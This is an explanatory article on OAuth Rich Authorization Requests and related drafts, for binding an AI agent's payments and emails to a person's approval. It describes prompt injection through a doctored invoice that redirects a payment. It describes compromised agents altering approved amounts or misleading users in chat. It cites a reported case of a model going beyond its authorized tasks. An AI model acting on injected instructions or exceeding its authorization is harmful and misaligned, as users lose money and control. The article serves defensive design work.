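# Rich Authorization Requests in OAuth 2.0 for Human Approval of AI Agents' Actions

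## How OAuth grants access, and what a scope leaves out

OAuth 2.0 is a protocol that lets a person give one piece of software access to their account at another service without sharing the password. Most people know it from the screen where they choose whether an app may see their calendar or photos. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards as numbered documents called RFCs, released it in 2012. In May 2023 Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), added a way for software to request permission for one exactly described action, such as a single payment. They had banking and document signing in mind, but the same idea now matters for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task for a user, often by calling other companies' servers.

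A person might ask an agent to pay an invoice of €123.50 to Merchant A, whose account number (IBAN) is DE02100100109307118603. The person's bank runs a payment API, which lets programs order transfers. The agent needs a way to show the bank that the person agreed.

### From the password to the token

The crude way to give an agent access to a customer's bank account is to give it the customer's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords with applications. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text, and can do far more than the task needs for as long as the password works. The customer can shut out one application only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposes the whole account.

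OAuth gives the application a credential of its own, the access token, and defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here the bank's customer. The client is the application that asks for access, here the agent or the app that runs it. The resource server hosts the API that carries out the action, here the bank's payment API. The authorization server logs the customer in, asks for approval and issues tokens. A bank may run the last two as one server, or let one authorization server issue tokens for several APIs. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the planned successor to OAuth 2.0, keeps these roles. Its draft 16, dated September 2026, is still a work in progress.

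In the most common form of the protocol, the authorization code flow, the payment goes like this:

1. The client sends the customer's browser to the authorization server, along with the client's identifier, a return address and a scope, which is a short text label for a kind of access. Here the label is `payments`.
2. The authorization server logs the customer in and shows a consent screen, with a question such as "Allow this assistant to make payments from your account?" The customer agrees.
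3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of at most ten minutes.
4. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server, proves its own identity if it has credentials to do so, and receives an access token. This detour keeps the token out of the browser, where others might read it.
5. The client calls the payment API, attaches the token, and orders a transfer of €123.50 to Merchant A. The resource server checks the token and makes the transfer.

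The bank first receives the amount and the payee in step 5, but the customer gave approval in step 2, when the authorization server knew neither. Hardt and colleagues present this division of work as a simplification, because the authorization server evaluates the access policy once, when it creates the token, and afterwards the resource server only has to validate the token. This works well for an app that reads a profile, but a customer making a payment has to decide before the authorization server can show them the amount and the payee.

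The usual kind of access token is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the companion standard on bearer tokens, define it as a token that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other party in possession of it can. The client puts the token in a header of its web request, and the resource server requires no proof that the sender is the client that received it. A thief who copies the token from a log file can therefore order payments just as the agent can. Jones and Hardt also list the threats of replay, in which an attacker presents a token that has already been used, and redirection, in which an attacker uses a token meant for one server at another.

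A sender-constrained token prevents most misuse of stolen tokens, because the client must prove that it knows a secret before the resource server accepts the token. Hardt and colleagues recommend such tokens in the 2026 draft. The constraint restricts who may use the token, but the scope still determines what that client may do with it.

One approval on the consent screen can also cover payments made long after the invoice that prompted it. Hardt's sample token lasts an hour, and the authorization server may issue a refresh token with it, which the client can use to get new access tokens after the first one expires.

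### What "payments" permits

A scope is a list of case-sensitive strings separated by spaces. Each authorization server decides which strings exist and what they mean. Jones and Hardt add that scope values have no central registry and are meant for programs to read, so the bank has to write its own sentence for the consent screen. The grammar in Hardt's standard does not allow for structure inside a string. For instance, it excludes the double quotation mark, so a client cannot put unencoded JSON (the common text format for structured data) into a scope.

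If the bank defines `payments` as permission to order transfers, the label sorts possible calls like this:

| Call to the bank | Within the scope `payments` | What the customer asked for |
|---|---|---|
| €123.50 to Merchant A | yes | yes |
| €1,235.00 to Merchant A | yes | no |
| €123.50 to a different IBAN | yes | no |
| €123.50 to Merchant A, a second time | yes | no |
| Read the list of past transactions | no | no |

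The scope keeps the agent out of the transaction history, but it doesn't distinguish between the first four rows. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell use almost the same example to explain why they wrote RFC 9396. They say a scope is enough for read access to a profile but can't express a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A.

An OAuth scope names a kind of operation, such as a transfer, but not its particulars, such as €123.50 to Merchant A. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, call these the operator and the operands, terms borrowed from programming. In their example, a user wants to transfer $100 to Bob. Under OAuth the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and the user has to agree to that or drop the task. They also simulated hostile calls that kept the operator but changed the operands, by altering the amount or redirecting the money. A scope-based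 check let every one of those calls through. This follows from the design, because a check that looks only at the kind of operation has nothing to compare an amount with. It also shows that the fault lies in the permission itself, which leaves out the amount and recipient that the user specified.

The bank could define narrower scopes, such as `transfer_up_to_500`, for a few round limits, but it would need far too many to cover every combination of amount and payee. Amounts up to €1,000 in steps of one cent make 100,000 values, so with 1,000 possible payees the bank would need 100 million scopes. Windley (2023), in *OAuth and Fine-grained Access Control*, describes a similar problem in a photo-sharing service, where a million users might have 50 million albums and the app would have to update its scopes whenever someone shared an album. He concludes that such rules belong in a separate policy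 system, but still regards OAuth as the right tool for letting an outside application use an API on a customer's behalf.

Some particulars do not even exist when the client asks for permission. Sharma and colleagues give the task of transferring a quarter of one's balance at one bank to another bank, where the amount depends on a figure the agent has yet to look up. (Their own proposal, PAuth, derives the permission from the user's stated task.)

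A spending limit at the bank is a useful backstop, but it is a general boundary that an administrator sets for all tasks, while the customer's approval concerns one particular task. As Sharma and colleagues put it, a cap of $500 per transaction does not mean that an agent told to pay $100 may pay $499.

### Why agents raise the stakes

Broad scopes have been tolerable partly because ordinary clients are predictable. A budgeting app or a shop's checkout page with a `payments` token is permitted to make many payments that it has no code to make. A developer wrote the payment call, and an auditor can read the code to see where the amount comes from.

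An agent lacks that second limit because it chooses its calls at run time, based on what it has read and what earlier calls returned. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that agents can come up with actions nobody listed in a scope. A successful test run doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave later, either. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. In practice, many agents hold more authority than any scope would give them. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys (fixed secret strings that identify a calling program), and the rest let them inherit a human's credentials, which brings back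 the problem OAuth was supposed to solve.

Agents can also be misled by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will process, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose the invoice from Merchant A contains a line in tiny print stating that the merchant has changed banks and giving a new IBAN. An agent that acts on this line will order a transfer of €123.50 to the attacker's account. The token is genuine, and the scope allows the call because it is a transfer.

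Security engineers have long called this general pattern the confused deputy, a program that holds authority from one party and mistakenly uses it for another. For example, a compiler might have permission to write to a computer's billing file when the user running it does not. If the user names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler checks only its own permission, it overwrites the billing records. The agent with the doctored invoice is in the same position. Its authority comes from the bank's customer, but its instruction comes from the attacker, who doesn't need to steal a token. A sender-constrained token doesn't prevent this attack, because the right client is sending the call.

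If the token covered only a payment of €123.50 to the IBAN the customer approved, the bank could refuse the redirected payment even though the agent had been fooled. Ibrahim and Li argue similarly for least privilege, the principle that a program should hold no more authority than its task requires, and they doubt that instructions in a prompt can reliably protect an agent once it has powerful tools. But if the agent reads the doctored invoice before it asks for permission, the false IBAN goes into the request, and the customer has to notice it.

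An agent may also overstep when no attacker is involved. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in those tests the model tended to go beyond the scope of its authorized tasks without checking back.

### Where RFC 9396 came from

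Work on more specific authorization requests predates concern about payments by AI agents. In open banking, banks let other companies' software read accounts or start payments at the customer's request. In remote electronic signing, a person approves a signature on a document through a server. Both need the person's agreement to a single transaction, but an ordinary OAuth token permits a range of them. Torsten Lodderstedt described this problem in an essay, *Transaction Authorization or why we need to re-think OAuth scopes*, which he announced to the IETF's OAuth working group on 20 April 2019, in a message that Pedro Igor (2019) quoted in his reply.

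One workaround developers already used was to send a scope such as `payment` with a separate parameter that held the details. Lodderstedt objected that the authorization server then has to know which parameter belongs to which scope in each application, and that this makes it hard to build a general OAuth product.

In *Comments back to “Transaction Authorization or why we need to re-think OAuth scopes”*, Sakimura (2019) doubted that anything new was needed. OpenID Connect, a login protocol built on top of OAuth, already had a structured parameter called `claims`. Its designers had introduced the parameter because they thought that putting structure inside a scope would go against the idea of scopes as plain strings separated by spaces. Sakimura showed how `claims` could carry a payment. He also argued that an authorization server has to understand an application's content anyway to handle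 a request that contains it.

Lodderstedt answered in the comments that `claims` was meant for requesting information about a user. It also required the server to enable OpenID Connect and issue a user identifier, which a bank might not want to do. Sakimura replied that the identifier could be temporary, and that somebody had to be able to trace a disputed transaction to the person who authorized it.

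In the same thread, Lodderstedt sketched his alternative, a "structured scope" made of JSON objects, each with a type that the authorization server uses to choose which module should process it. One object described a payment of €123.50 to the IBAN in the example above. The other was a request for a signature on a mobile phone contract, identified by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the document's contents.

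By September of that year the sketch had become an IETF draft, Lodderstedt (2019), *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, and the structured scope had become a separate parameter called `authorization_details`. Scopes did not change, and RFC 9396 lets a client send both scopes and `authorization_details` in one request, partly so that existing applications can move over gradually. Sakimura lost the argument about reusing `claims`, but the finished standard is consistent with his remark about understanding the content, since it requires an authorization server to reject any type of request it does not know.

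## The authorization_details object

An agent that wants the bank to pay Merchant A's invoice describes the payment in the `authorization_details` parameter. The request below follows an example by Lodderstedt and colleagues, with an invoice number as the payment reference:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "locations": ["https://example.com/payments"],
    "actions": ["initiate", "status", "cancel"],
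    "creditorName": "Merchant A",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50" },
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 2026-118"
  }
]
```

The square brackets mark an array, a list that can hold several objects. This one holds a single object, in curly braces, whose fields each have a name and a value. The bank can compare these values with the transfer the agent later orders.

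### What each field means

Every object must have a `type` field, which names its authorization details type. The type defines which fields the object may contain and what they mean. RFC 9396 leaves these definitions to others, so `payment_initiation` is only an example. Each authorization server decides which types it accepts and how to interpret them.

The same name can therefore have different definitions at two banks. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), an OAuth working group draft (version 00, August 2026), proposes a way for servers to publish their definitions. Its sample definition is also for a type named `payment_initiation`, but the amount field is `instructed_amount` instead of `instructedAmount`. A server with that definition would reject the request above because the amount and the payee's account are not under the required names, and because the only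 action it permits is `initiate`.

If many organizations' servers will share a type, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend naming it with a web address the designer controls, such as `https://scheme.example.org/files`, so that two designers don't choose the same name. They also suggest using only ASCII characters, because some characters look identical but have different codes. If a developer typed a Cyrillic "а" in `payment_initiation`, the server would not recognize the type.

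RFC 9396 offers five common fields that a type may adopt:

| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `locations` | where the client wants to use the permission, usually the web address of a resource server | `https://example.com/payments` |
| `actions` | kinds of action | `initiate`, `cancel` |
| `datatypes` | kinds of data | `contacts`, `photos` |
| `identifier` | one particular resource at the API | `account-14-32-32-3` |
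| `privileges` | levels of privilege | `admin` |

The `locations` field is useful when one authorization server issues tokens for several APIs. A scope called `read` might apply to both a mail service and a file store, but an object that lists only the mail server's address gives the client no access to the files.

Apart from `identifier`, the common fields describe what Sharma and colleagues call the operator. The operands, such as an amount or a payee, go into fields that the API's designers define. In the payment, `instructedAmount` holds the sum and currency, `creditorName` and `creditorAccount` identify the payee, and `remittanceInformationUnstructured` holds the transfer's reference. The object doesn't name an account to debit, because the customer can choose one during approval.

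The amount is a string, not a JSON number. Many programs would store the number 123.50 as 123.5. The strings `123.50` and `123.5` are different, and RFC 9396 doesn't let a server normalize strings before comparing them. The pattern in Zehavi's sample definition accepts both spellings, so a payment API that compared strings might refuse an order for `123.5` after the customer had approved `123.50`. A type can avoid this by requiring two decimal places for euro amounts.

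### How fields combine

If the common fields of an object have several values, the client is asking for every combination of them. Lodderstedt and colleagues illustrate this with an API for customer data. First, the client sends one object with two actions and two datatypes (both examples leave out `locations` here):

```json
[
  {
    "type": "customer_information",
    "actions": ["read", "write"],
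    "datatypes": ["contacts", "photos"]
  }
]
```

In the second version, the client splits the same values between two objects:

```json
[
  { "type": "customer_information", "actions": ["read"], "datatypes": ["contacts"] },
  { "type": "customer_information", "actions": ["write"], "datatypes": ["photos"] }
]
```

The first request asks for four rights and the second for two:

| Right | One object | Two objects |
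|---|---|---|
| Read contacts | yes | yes |
| Write contacts | yes | no |
| Read photos | yes | no |
| Write photos | yes | yes |

In general, an object with *a* actions, *d* datatypes and *l* locations is a request for *a* × *d* × *l* rights, while the rights in separate objects are added together. RFC 9396 also has a photo service example with two values in each of these fields, so six values produce eight rights (ignoring an additional field for map coordinates). Three actions, four datatypes and two locations would produce 24 rights, and a person can easily read those nine values on a consent screen without realizing how many rights they are granting.

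A type can also let one object pair each resource with its own access. In RFC 9396's file store example, a `permissions` field lists the access the client wants for each path, which is read for `/myfiles/A` and both read and write for `/myfiles/A/X`.

To request authorization for two payments, the client should send two objects of the same type. If a type allowed one object to list several amounts and several payees, a server might treat €100 and €20 with Merchants A and B as four permitted payments, one for each combination of amount and merchant.

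A request can also combine a narrow payment with much broader access. One example in RFC 9396 combines the €123.50 payment with an `account_information` object, which covers listing the customer's accounts and reading their balances and transactions. An agent that only needs to pay the invoice should leave this object out, since the customer would otherwise give it access to their financial history when approving the payment.

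### Requests the server must refuse

RFC 9396 requires the authorization server to stop processing a request and return the error `invalid_authorization_details` in five cases. For a payment type that requires an amount and an account, they might look like this:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The server does not know the type | `"type": "payment_initation"`, with a typing error |
| The type does not define one of the fields | `"repeat": "monthly"` |
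| A field has the wrong kind of value | the amount as a number, where the type expects a string |
| A field has an invalid value | `"currency": "EURO"`, where the type expects a three-letter code |
| A required field is missing | no `creditorAccount` |

These mistakes are easy to make. In RFC 9396's own example for tax records, `actions` is a single string, although the RFC defines that common field as an array of strings. A server would have to refuse the request unless the definition of the tax type allowed a single string.

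The rule about unknown fields matters most for approval. Many web services ignore fields they don't recognize, which helps old and new software work together. But suppose the bank's payment API has added a `repeat` field for standing orders, and the authorization server doesn't recognize it yet. The agent asks for the €123.50 payment and adds `"repeat": "monthly"`. If the authorization server ignored the field, the customer would see and approve a single payment. If the server then copied the whole object into the token, the payment API would recognize the field and set up monthly payments totaling €1,482 a year.

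A server that ignores a field can also remove a limit. If a client adds `"validUntil": "2026-10-31"` to its request, a server that ignores this field could issue a permission that lasts longer than the client requested.

A server can automate many of these checks with JSON Schema, a language for describing what a JSON object may contain, which Lodderstedt and colleagues mention as an option. But a schema allows unknown fields unless its author sets `additionalProperties` to `false`, according to *Additional Properties*, a page of the JSON Schema tutorial.

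Zehavi's sample schema for payments doesn't reject unknown fields. It requires an amount and an IBAN and limits the reference text to 140 characters, but a request with `"repeat": "monthly"` would pass. A server that relied on the schema alone would therefore break RFC 9396's rule. The setting that rejects unknown fields covers only one level of the object, so each nested object, such as the one for the payee's account, needs its own.

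A designer who closes the schema has to list every field that legitimate requests will use. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), the June version of the same proposal, gives an example in which the agent orders the €123.50 payment without sufficient permission. The payment API responds with an object for the agent to use in its authorization request, and adds two fields to the payment, `interaction_id` and `risk_profile` (set to `B-71`). The draft's sample schema doesn't list either field, or even the payee's name. An authorization server that treated the schema as complete would have to refuse the object that the bank's own API built.

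The same rule applies to proposed fields for agents. Chen and Su (2026) propose two in *Policy and Lifecycle Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests*, an individual draft (version 00, February 2026) that expired on 8 August 2026. With `policy_context`, a client asks the server to apply a certain level of security policy, such as `financial_grade_v1`. With `lifecycle_binding`, the permission ends when the agent's task finishes or fails, even if the token has not expired. Both could make an approval safer, but a server must refuse them until the type's definition includes them. Chen and Su also require the server to explain the policy context to the person during approval, which seems necessary because few people would know what `financial_grade_v1` means.

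A request that passes all of these checks may still contain false information. The `creditorName` field, for instance, is free text. RFC 9396 requires the server to sanitize the data it receives so that a name containing web code can't alter the consent screen, but sanitizing won't catch the name of the wrong company. The IBAN pattern in Zehavi's schema accepts any 15 to 34 capital letters and digits, so it accepts both Merchant A's account number and the attacker's from the doctored invoice.

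### A type for sending an email

The agent might want to email Merchant A a question about the invoice before paying it. An email is harder to describe than a payment because most of what matters is in the text, which may run to several pages.

An example for electronic signatures in RFC 9396 deals with a similar problem. The client lists each document's hash together with a label, such as "Credit Contract". The person reads the label, and the signing service uses the hash to check that it is signing the right file. A type for email can borrow this idea:

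```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://mail.example.com/types/send-email",
    "locations": ["https://mail.example.com/api"],
    "to": ["billing@merchant-a.example"],
    "cc": [],
    "bcc": [],
    "subject": "Question about invoice 2026-118",
    "attachments": [
      {
        "filename": "invoice-2026-118.pdf",
        "hash": "HZQzZmMAIWekfGH0/ZKW1nsdt0xg3H6bZYztgsMTLw0="
      }
    ],
    "bodyHash": "sTOgwOm+474gFj0q0x1iSNspKqbcse4IeiqlDg/HWuI=",
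    "hashAlgorithm": "SHA-256"
  }
]
```

The two hashes are placeholders from the signing example. The object has no `actions` field because the type covers only one action, sending this message. When the agent submits the email, the mail server hashes the text and compares the result with `bodyHash`. If the agent has changed even one character of the text since the approval, the hashes differ and the server rejects the message.

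A person and a machine are good at checking different parts of this object:

| Field | What a person can judge | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| `to`, `cc`, `bcc` | whether these people should get the message, though a lookalike address is easy to miss | that the message goes to exactly these addresses |
| `subject` | whether it fits the task | that it is the same string |
| `filename` | whether such a file belongs in the message | that the name is the same, which says nothing about the contents |
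| attachment `hash` | nothing | that the file is the one in the request |
| `bodyHash` | nothing | that the text is the one in the request |
| `type`, `locations` | very little | that the server knows the type and the address is its own |

The mail server can check whether the text has changed, but the person has to read it to judge whether it should be sent. The authorization server therefore needs the full text as well as the object, and it should compute the hash itself before showing the text. Otherwise a client could show the person a harmless message and put the hash of a different one in the request. The signing example has the same weakness, because nothing in the object proves that the document behind the hash is a credit contract.

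Using a hash is more complicated than putting the whole text into the object, but it keeps the request short. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that requests can become very long when the client sends them as part of a web address, and a SHA-256 hash in this format takes up 44 characters regardless of the length of the message. They also want servers to share the details with other parties only on a need-to-know basis, and a hash keeps the text of the email out of the token. However, a hash offers little secrecy for very short messages, because anyone who sees the hash of "Yes" can find the message by hashing a few likely answers.

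The designer also has to define exactly which text the client hashes. Mail software may change line breaks or add a company footer, and either would change the hash even though a reader would consider the email the same. HTML messages cause the opposite problem, because an image loaded from a web server can change after the approval without changing the message's code or its hash. A cautious designer would allow only plain text.

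The type should also require all three recipient fields, even when they are empty. If `bcc` were optional, one server might interpret its absence as meaning no hidden recipients, and another as permission for the agent to add anyone.

### Types that stay broad

Structure alone does not make a request narrow. RFC 9396 includes this object in a discussion of how servers compare permissions:

```json
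[
  { "type": "example_api", "privileges": ["admin"] }
]
```

In that example, `admin` allows the client to perform any of the API's functions. The object is valid under its type and has the same form as the payment request, but it grants as much access as a scope called `admin` would, and much more than a plain scope like `transfer_up_to_500`. Even a modest-looking value can include others. In the same discussion, a client with `write` access can also read, because the API's designers defined `write` that way.

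Optional fields are less conspicuous. If the bank's payment type makes `instructedAmount` optional, an agent can send a valid request without it. If the bank also treats a missing amount as no limit, the customer's approval covers a payment of any size to Merchant A. One example in RFC 9396 has the type `financial-transaction`, the action `withdraw`, an account identifier and the currency USD, but no amount, although the example is only meant to show how common and API-specific fields can appear together. Zehavi's sample schema avoids this gap by requiring both the amount and the payee's account.

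A missing field can reasonably mean "everything" when an earlier approval sets the limit. In another of RFC 9396's examples, the customer has already approved the payment, and the client uses an object containing only the type and the location to request a token. The client gets all the payment permissions that the customer approved for that server. A first request has no earlier approval, so a missing field should lead to a refusal, or the type should define a missing field as "none".

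The €123.50 request also has no field for the number of payments, so, like the scope, it doesn't rule out the agent paying Merchant A twice. Zehavi's sample definition describes the type as permission for "a single payment", but that phrase is in a description field that clients must not rely on for authorization decisions. The limit should be in the binding part of the definition or in a required field that a server can check. RFC 9396's tax example handles time limits better, with one field that restricts the request to the tax year 2018 and another that limits access to 30 days.

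Some types are broad on purpose. In *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (individual draft, version 00, June 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose a type called `rego_policy`, whose main field contains a small program in Rego, a language for writing access rules. The resource server would run the program each time the agent tries to act. They argue that a user who asks an agent to find and buy a laptop can't list the necessary steps in advance, because the steps depend on the products and prices the agent finds, and that a narrow scope would keep interrupting the agent.

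In the example, the Rego program lets an agent search for products and add them to a cart if its user is a premium customer. The object also contains the common fields `actions` and `locations`, which set an outer limit that the authorization server can check without running Rego. A person could judge those fields, but the program is much harder to judge, partly because most people can't read code. Even someone who knows Rego can't be sure from the text alone what the program will allow, because the resource server assembles the data it tests, such as whether the user is a premium customer.

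Liu and colleagues recommend that policies deny everything they don't explicitly allow, but the authorization server doesn't enforce this, so a policy that allows everything by default could meet the draft's formal requirements. The authorization server is supposed to judge whether the proposed limits suit the client and the user, but it does so without fully evaluating the policy. It should also check that the policy stays within the common fields, but the draft describes this check as approximate and leaves final responsibility to the resource server. The person who approves such a request therefore relies heavily on whoever wrote the policy, which in this proposal may be the agent itself.

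## Who describes the action, and how the description is protected

When an agent asks for permission to pay Merchant A, the authorization server normally knows nothing about the payment except what the client has written. The client fills in the `authorization_details`, packs the JSON into a web address and sends the customer's browser there. In the address, the amount looks like this:

```
%22amount%22%3A%22123%2E50%22
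```

Each percent sign and the two characters after it stand for a punctuation mark (`%22` is a quotation mark). Anyone who can edit the address can change the amount. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that users can change the details in transit, and a malicious browser extension could do the same. HTTPS encrypts the connections into and out of the browser, but Sakimura, Bradley and Jones (2021) explain in *JWT-Secured Authorization Request* (RFC 9101) that the encryption ends inside the browser.

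An altered authorization URL doesn't always lead to theft. Suppose a browser extension replaces Merchant A's IBAN with the attacker's, and the customer doesn't notice on the consent screen. If the agent orders the payment to Merchant A, the payment API refuses because the approval names a different account. But the attacker gets the money if the client copies the payee from the approved details, which the authorization server returns with the token. A careful client would detect the change by comparing those details with its original request. Lodderstedt, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *OAuth 2.0 Pushed Authorization Requests* (RFC 9126), accept that clients and users can detect some changes, but consider early prevention more robust.

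The address can also leak, because web servers log addresses and browsers may pass them on to other sites. A stranger could then learn whom the customer pays and how much.

### Signed requests

RFC 9101 lets the client sign its request. The client signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the client signed exactly this text. For the invoice, the procedure goes like this:

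1. The client puts all the parameters of its request, including `authorization_details`, into a JSON Web Token (JWT), a standard format for signed JSON data. The result is called a request object.
2. The client signs the object and sends it through the browser in a parameter named `request`, along with its client identifier.
3. The authorization server checks the signature with a key that belongs to this client. If the check fails, it returns the error `invalid_request_object`.
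4. The server reads the payment from the signed object only. If the web address also contains an unsigned amount, the server ignores it.
5. The server shows the payment to the customer.

If the extension changes one digit of the IBAN, the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the request. The attacker could instead leave out the signed object and send an ordinary request, which Sakimura, Bradley and Jones call a downgrade attack. To prevent it, the bank has to change `require_signed_request_object` from its default of false to true, for the whole server or for the individual client.

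The server also has to carry out step 3. The documentation page *JWT-Secured Authorization Request (JAR)* says that earlier versions of AuthHero's authorization server software decoded the request object without verifying its signature, so any caller could forge the contents.

A signed object is only encoded, so an extension could still read the amount and the payee unless the client also encrypts the object. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe how an attacker could get around the encryption by copying the request and opening it on their own device. The authorization server then decrypts the request and displays the payment on the consent screen. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest showing only part of the data, or checking after login that the right user is there.

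### Pushed requests

RFC 9126 keeps the details out of the browser altogether:

1. The client sends the parameters directly to the authorization server over an encrypted connection and proves its identity with its usual credentials.
2. The server checks the request. If the client may not ask for payments, for instance, the server can refuse before it involves the customer.
3. The server stores the request and returns a `request_uri`, a reference with a random part that nobody can guess. It typically expires after 5 to 600 seconds.
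4. The client sends the browser to the authorization server with only its client identifier and the reference.
5. The server looks up the stored payment and shows it to the customer.

The extension has no amount to change, but it could swap one reference for another. If the agent has also pushed a request to pay €900 to a different supplier, an attacker who captured that reference could substitute it, and the customer would see the €900 payment. RFC 9126 recommends several defenses, including PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). With PKCE, the client creates a new secret for each request, sends a fingerprint of it with the request, and must reveal the secret to collect the token. The secret for the €123.50 request doesn't match the fingerprint sent with the €900 request, so the client can't use it to collect a token for the wrong payment.

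As with signing, an attacker can get around the protection if the server still accepts ordinary requests. A separate setting, `require_pushed_authorization_requests`, makes pushing compulsory, but it also defaults to false. Client authentication is limited too, because an agent installed on a customer's laptop often cannot keep a secret. It then identifies itself only by its public client identifier, which anyone can use to push a request.

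Pushing a request does not by itself produce a signature either, so if the client's operator later denies having asked for the payment, the bank has only its own records. Clients that need stronger proof can push a signed request object.

| Problem | Signed request | Pushed request |
|---|---|---|
| An extension changes the amount | the signature fails | the browser holds no amount |
| An extension reads the payment | possible, unless the client encrypts it | the browser holds only a reference |
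| An impostor uses the client's identifier | the signature fails | the server refuses, if the client has credentials |
| The client's operator denies the request later | the signature is evidence | no proof without a signed object |
| The agent enters the attacker's IBAN | no protection | no protection |

Both methods fail in the last row because they only show that the request arrived as the client sent it, so only the customer is left to notice that the details are wrong. When an agent takes the attacker's IBAN from a doctored invoice, the software around the language model signs whatever the model has filled in, and the signature is valid. Mistakes get through in the same way. An agent that misreads the German amount "123,50" as 12,350 would produce a validly signed request for €12,350.

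RFC 9101 allows a trusted third party to examine a request and sign it, so that the client can't ask for more than its operator agreed to. The RFC mainly discusses this as a way to stop apps from collecting unnecessary personal data, but a company could use it for its agents. A signing service with a list of the company's suppliers and their account numbers would refuse a request with an unknown IBAN. It could catch the doctored invoice because it doesn't rely on the invoice for the account number.

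### Details supplied by the payment API

The resource server can also write the description, since it implements the API and will carry out the action. Zehavi proposes this in version 04 of his draft (June 2026), where the client asks for permission only after the payment API has refused the agent's order.

In his €123.50 example, the token the client obtained at login is valid but doesn't cover the payment, so the API returns the error `insufficient_authorization_details`. The API can include the name of the type it requires, such as `payment_initiation`, and the client then looks up the definition and fills in the fields itself. The API can also return an object with the fields already filled in, as it does in this example. Once the customer approves, the client receives a new token and the agent repeats the order.

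A finished object prevents mistakes such as misspelled field names, and it can include values the agent couldn't know, such as the bank's risk rating for the payment. But the payment API doesn't sign it. The draft lets the client use the object but doesn't require the client to leave it unchanged, and the authorization server receives it as an ordinary request. A compromised agent could change €123.50 to €1,235.00 before the client signs or pushes the request. If the customer approves and the agent then orders €1,235.00, the order matches the approval. The payment API could in principle use the `interaction_id` it added to find the original order, but the draft doesn't define this check.

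The API may also include an `authorization_hint`, a string that helps the client find a token it already holds for equivalent details. If the client has one, it should try that token before asking the customer again. This is convenient for an agent that reads the same folder every day, but an agent making payments could pay twice. Zehavi forbids the hint when tokens are single-use, but one of his examples, a €100.00 payment, includes it. A client that followed the rules could use the customer's first approval for a second €100.00 payment to the same account, unless the payment API stopped it.

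Zehavi also recommends that the API leave sensitive data out of the object, for example by writing `account_1a` instead of an IBAN. The authorization server would then have to translate this label back for the consent screen, because customers could not recognize Merchant A from the label.

The draft places the object in the body of the API's response, which may not suit every protocol. In the thread *New Draft: OAuth Client Challenge Protocol*, Jean-François Lombardo (2026) of Amazon Web Services reported feedback on a similar draft of his own that protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, already use the body for their own messages. The alternative is a header, which has less room.

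### A signed transaction challenge

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the resource server sign its description and send it in a header. The individual draft (version 00, June 2026) expires on 27 December 2026. It treats the agent and the client as separate components. The agent is the component that tries to make the payment, and it may run on another company's server. The client is the software that communicates with the authorization server, such as an app on the user's phone.

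In the draft's example, an agent tries to pay £5,000 to a company called Example Ltd. With its order it sends a header stating that it supports transaction challenges, which it may do only if it can reach a client that handles them. The payment API refuses the order with the error `transaction_authorization_required` and attaches the challenge, a signed JWT with these fields, or claims:

| Claim | Value in the example | Purpose |
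|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://resource.example.com` | identifies the server that wrote the challenge |
| `aud` | `https://as.example.com` | identifies the authorization server that should process it |
| `iat`, `exp` | 16:00 and 16:05 UTC on 9 March 2024 | set the times of issue and expiry |
| `jti` | a unique identifier | identifies the challenge |
| `txn` | another unique identifier | links the challenge to the token |
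| `authorization_details` | initiate a payment of 5000.00 GBP to Example Ltd | describes the action |
| `reason` | "Approval is required before initiating this payment." | explains the request to a person |
| `reason_uri` (optional) | a web address for this transaction | leads to further information |
| `act` (optional) | the agent's identifier | shows who attempted the payment |

The agent must pass the challenge to the client unchanged and may not replace it with a description of its own. If one agent delegates the task to another, both must pass on the same challenge. The signature enforces this rule even against a compromised agent. If the agent changes £5,000 to £500, the client's signature check fails and the client must not submit the challenge.

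The agent can still make misleading claims in the chat, for instance that the payment is a refundable deposit. The client must therefore take anything it displays about the payment from the validated challenge, or from data at the payment API that the challenge identifies. Rosomakho and colleagues also recommend putting the challenge in a separate field, so that client software can distinguish it from the agent's messages.

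Before submitting the challenge, the client checks the signature, the issuer, the intended authorization server and the expiry time. It may also show the payment to the user, who can decline before the authorization server learns about the transaction, which the user may want to keep private.

The authorization server then verifies the signature with a public key, which the payment API can publish, and confirms that the challenge is current and addressed to it. It must recognize the payment API as a source of such challenges, and the client must have permission to request this kind of approval. If the challenge identifies the agent, the server must consider the agent's identity too, so that one agent can't use an approval meant for another. The payment must also be "sufficiently described."

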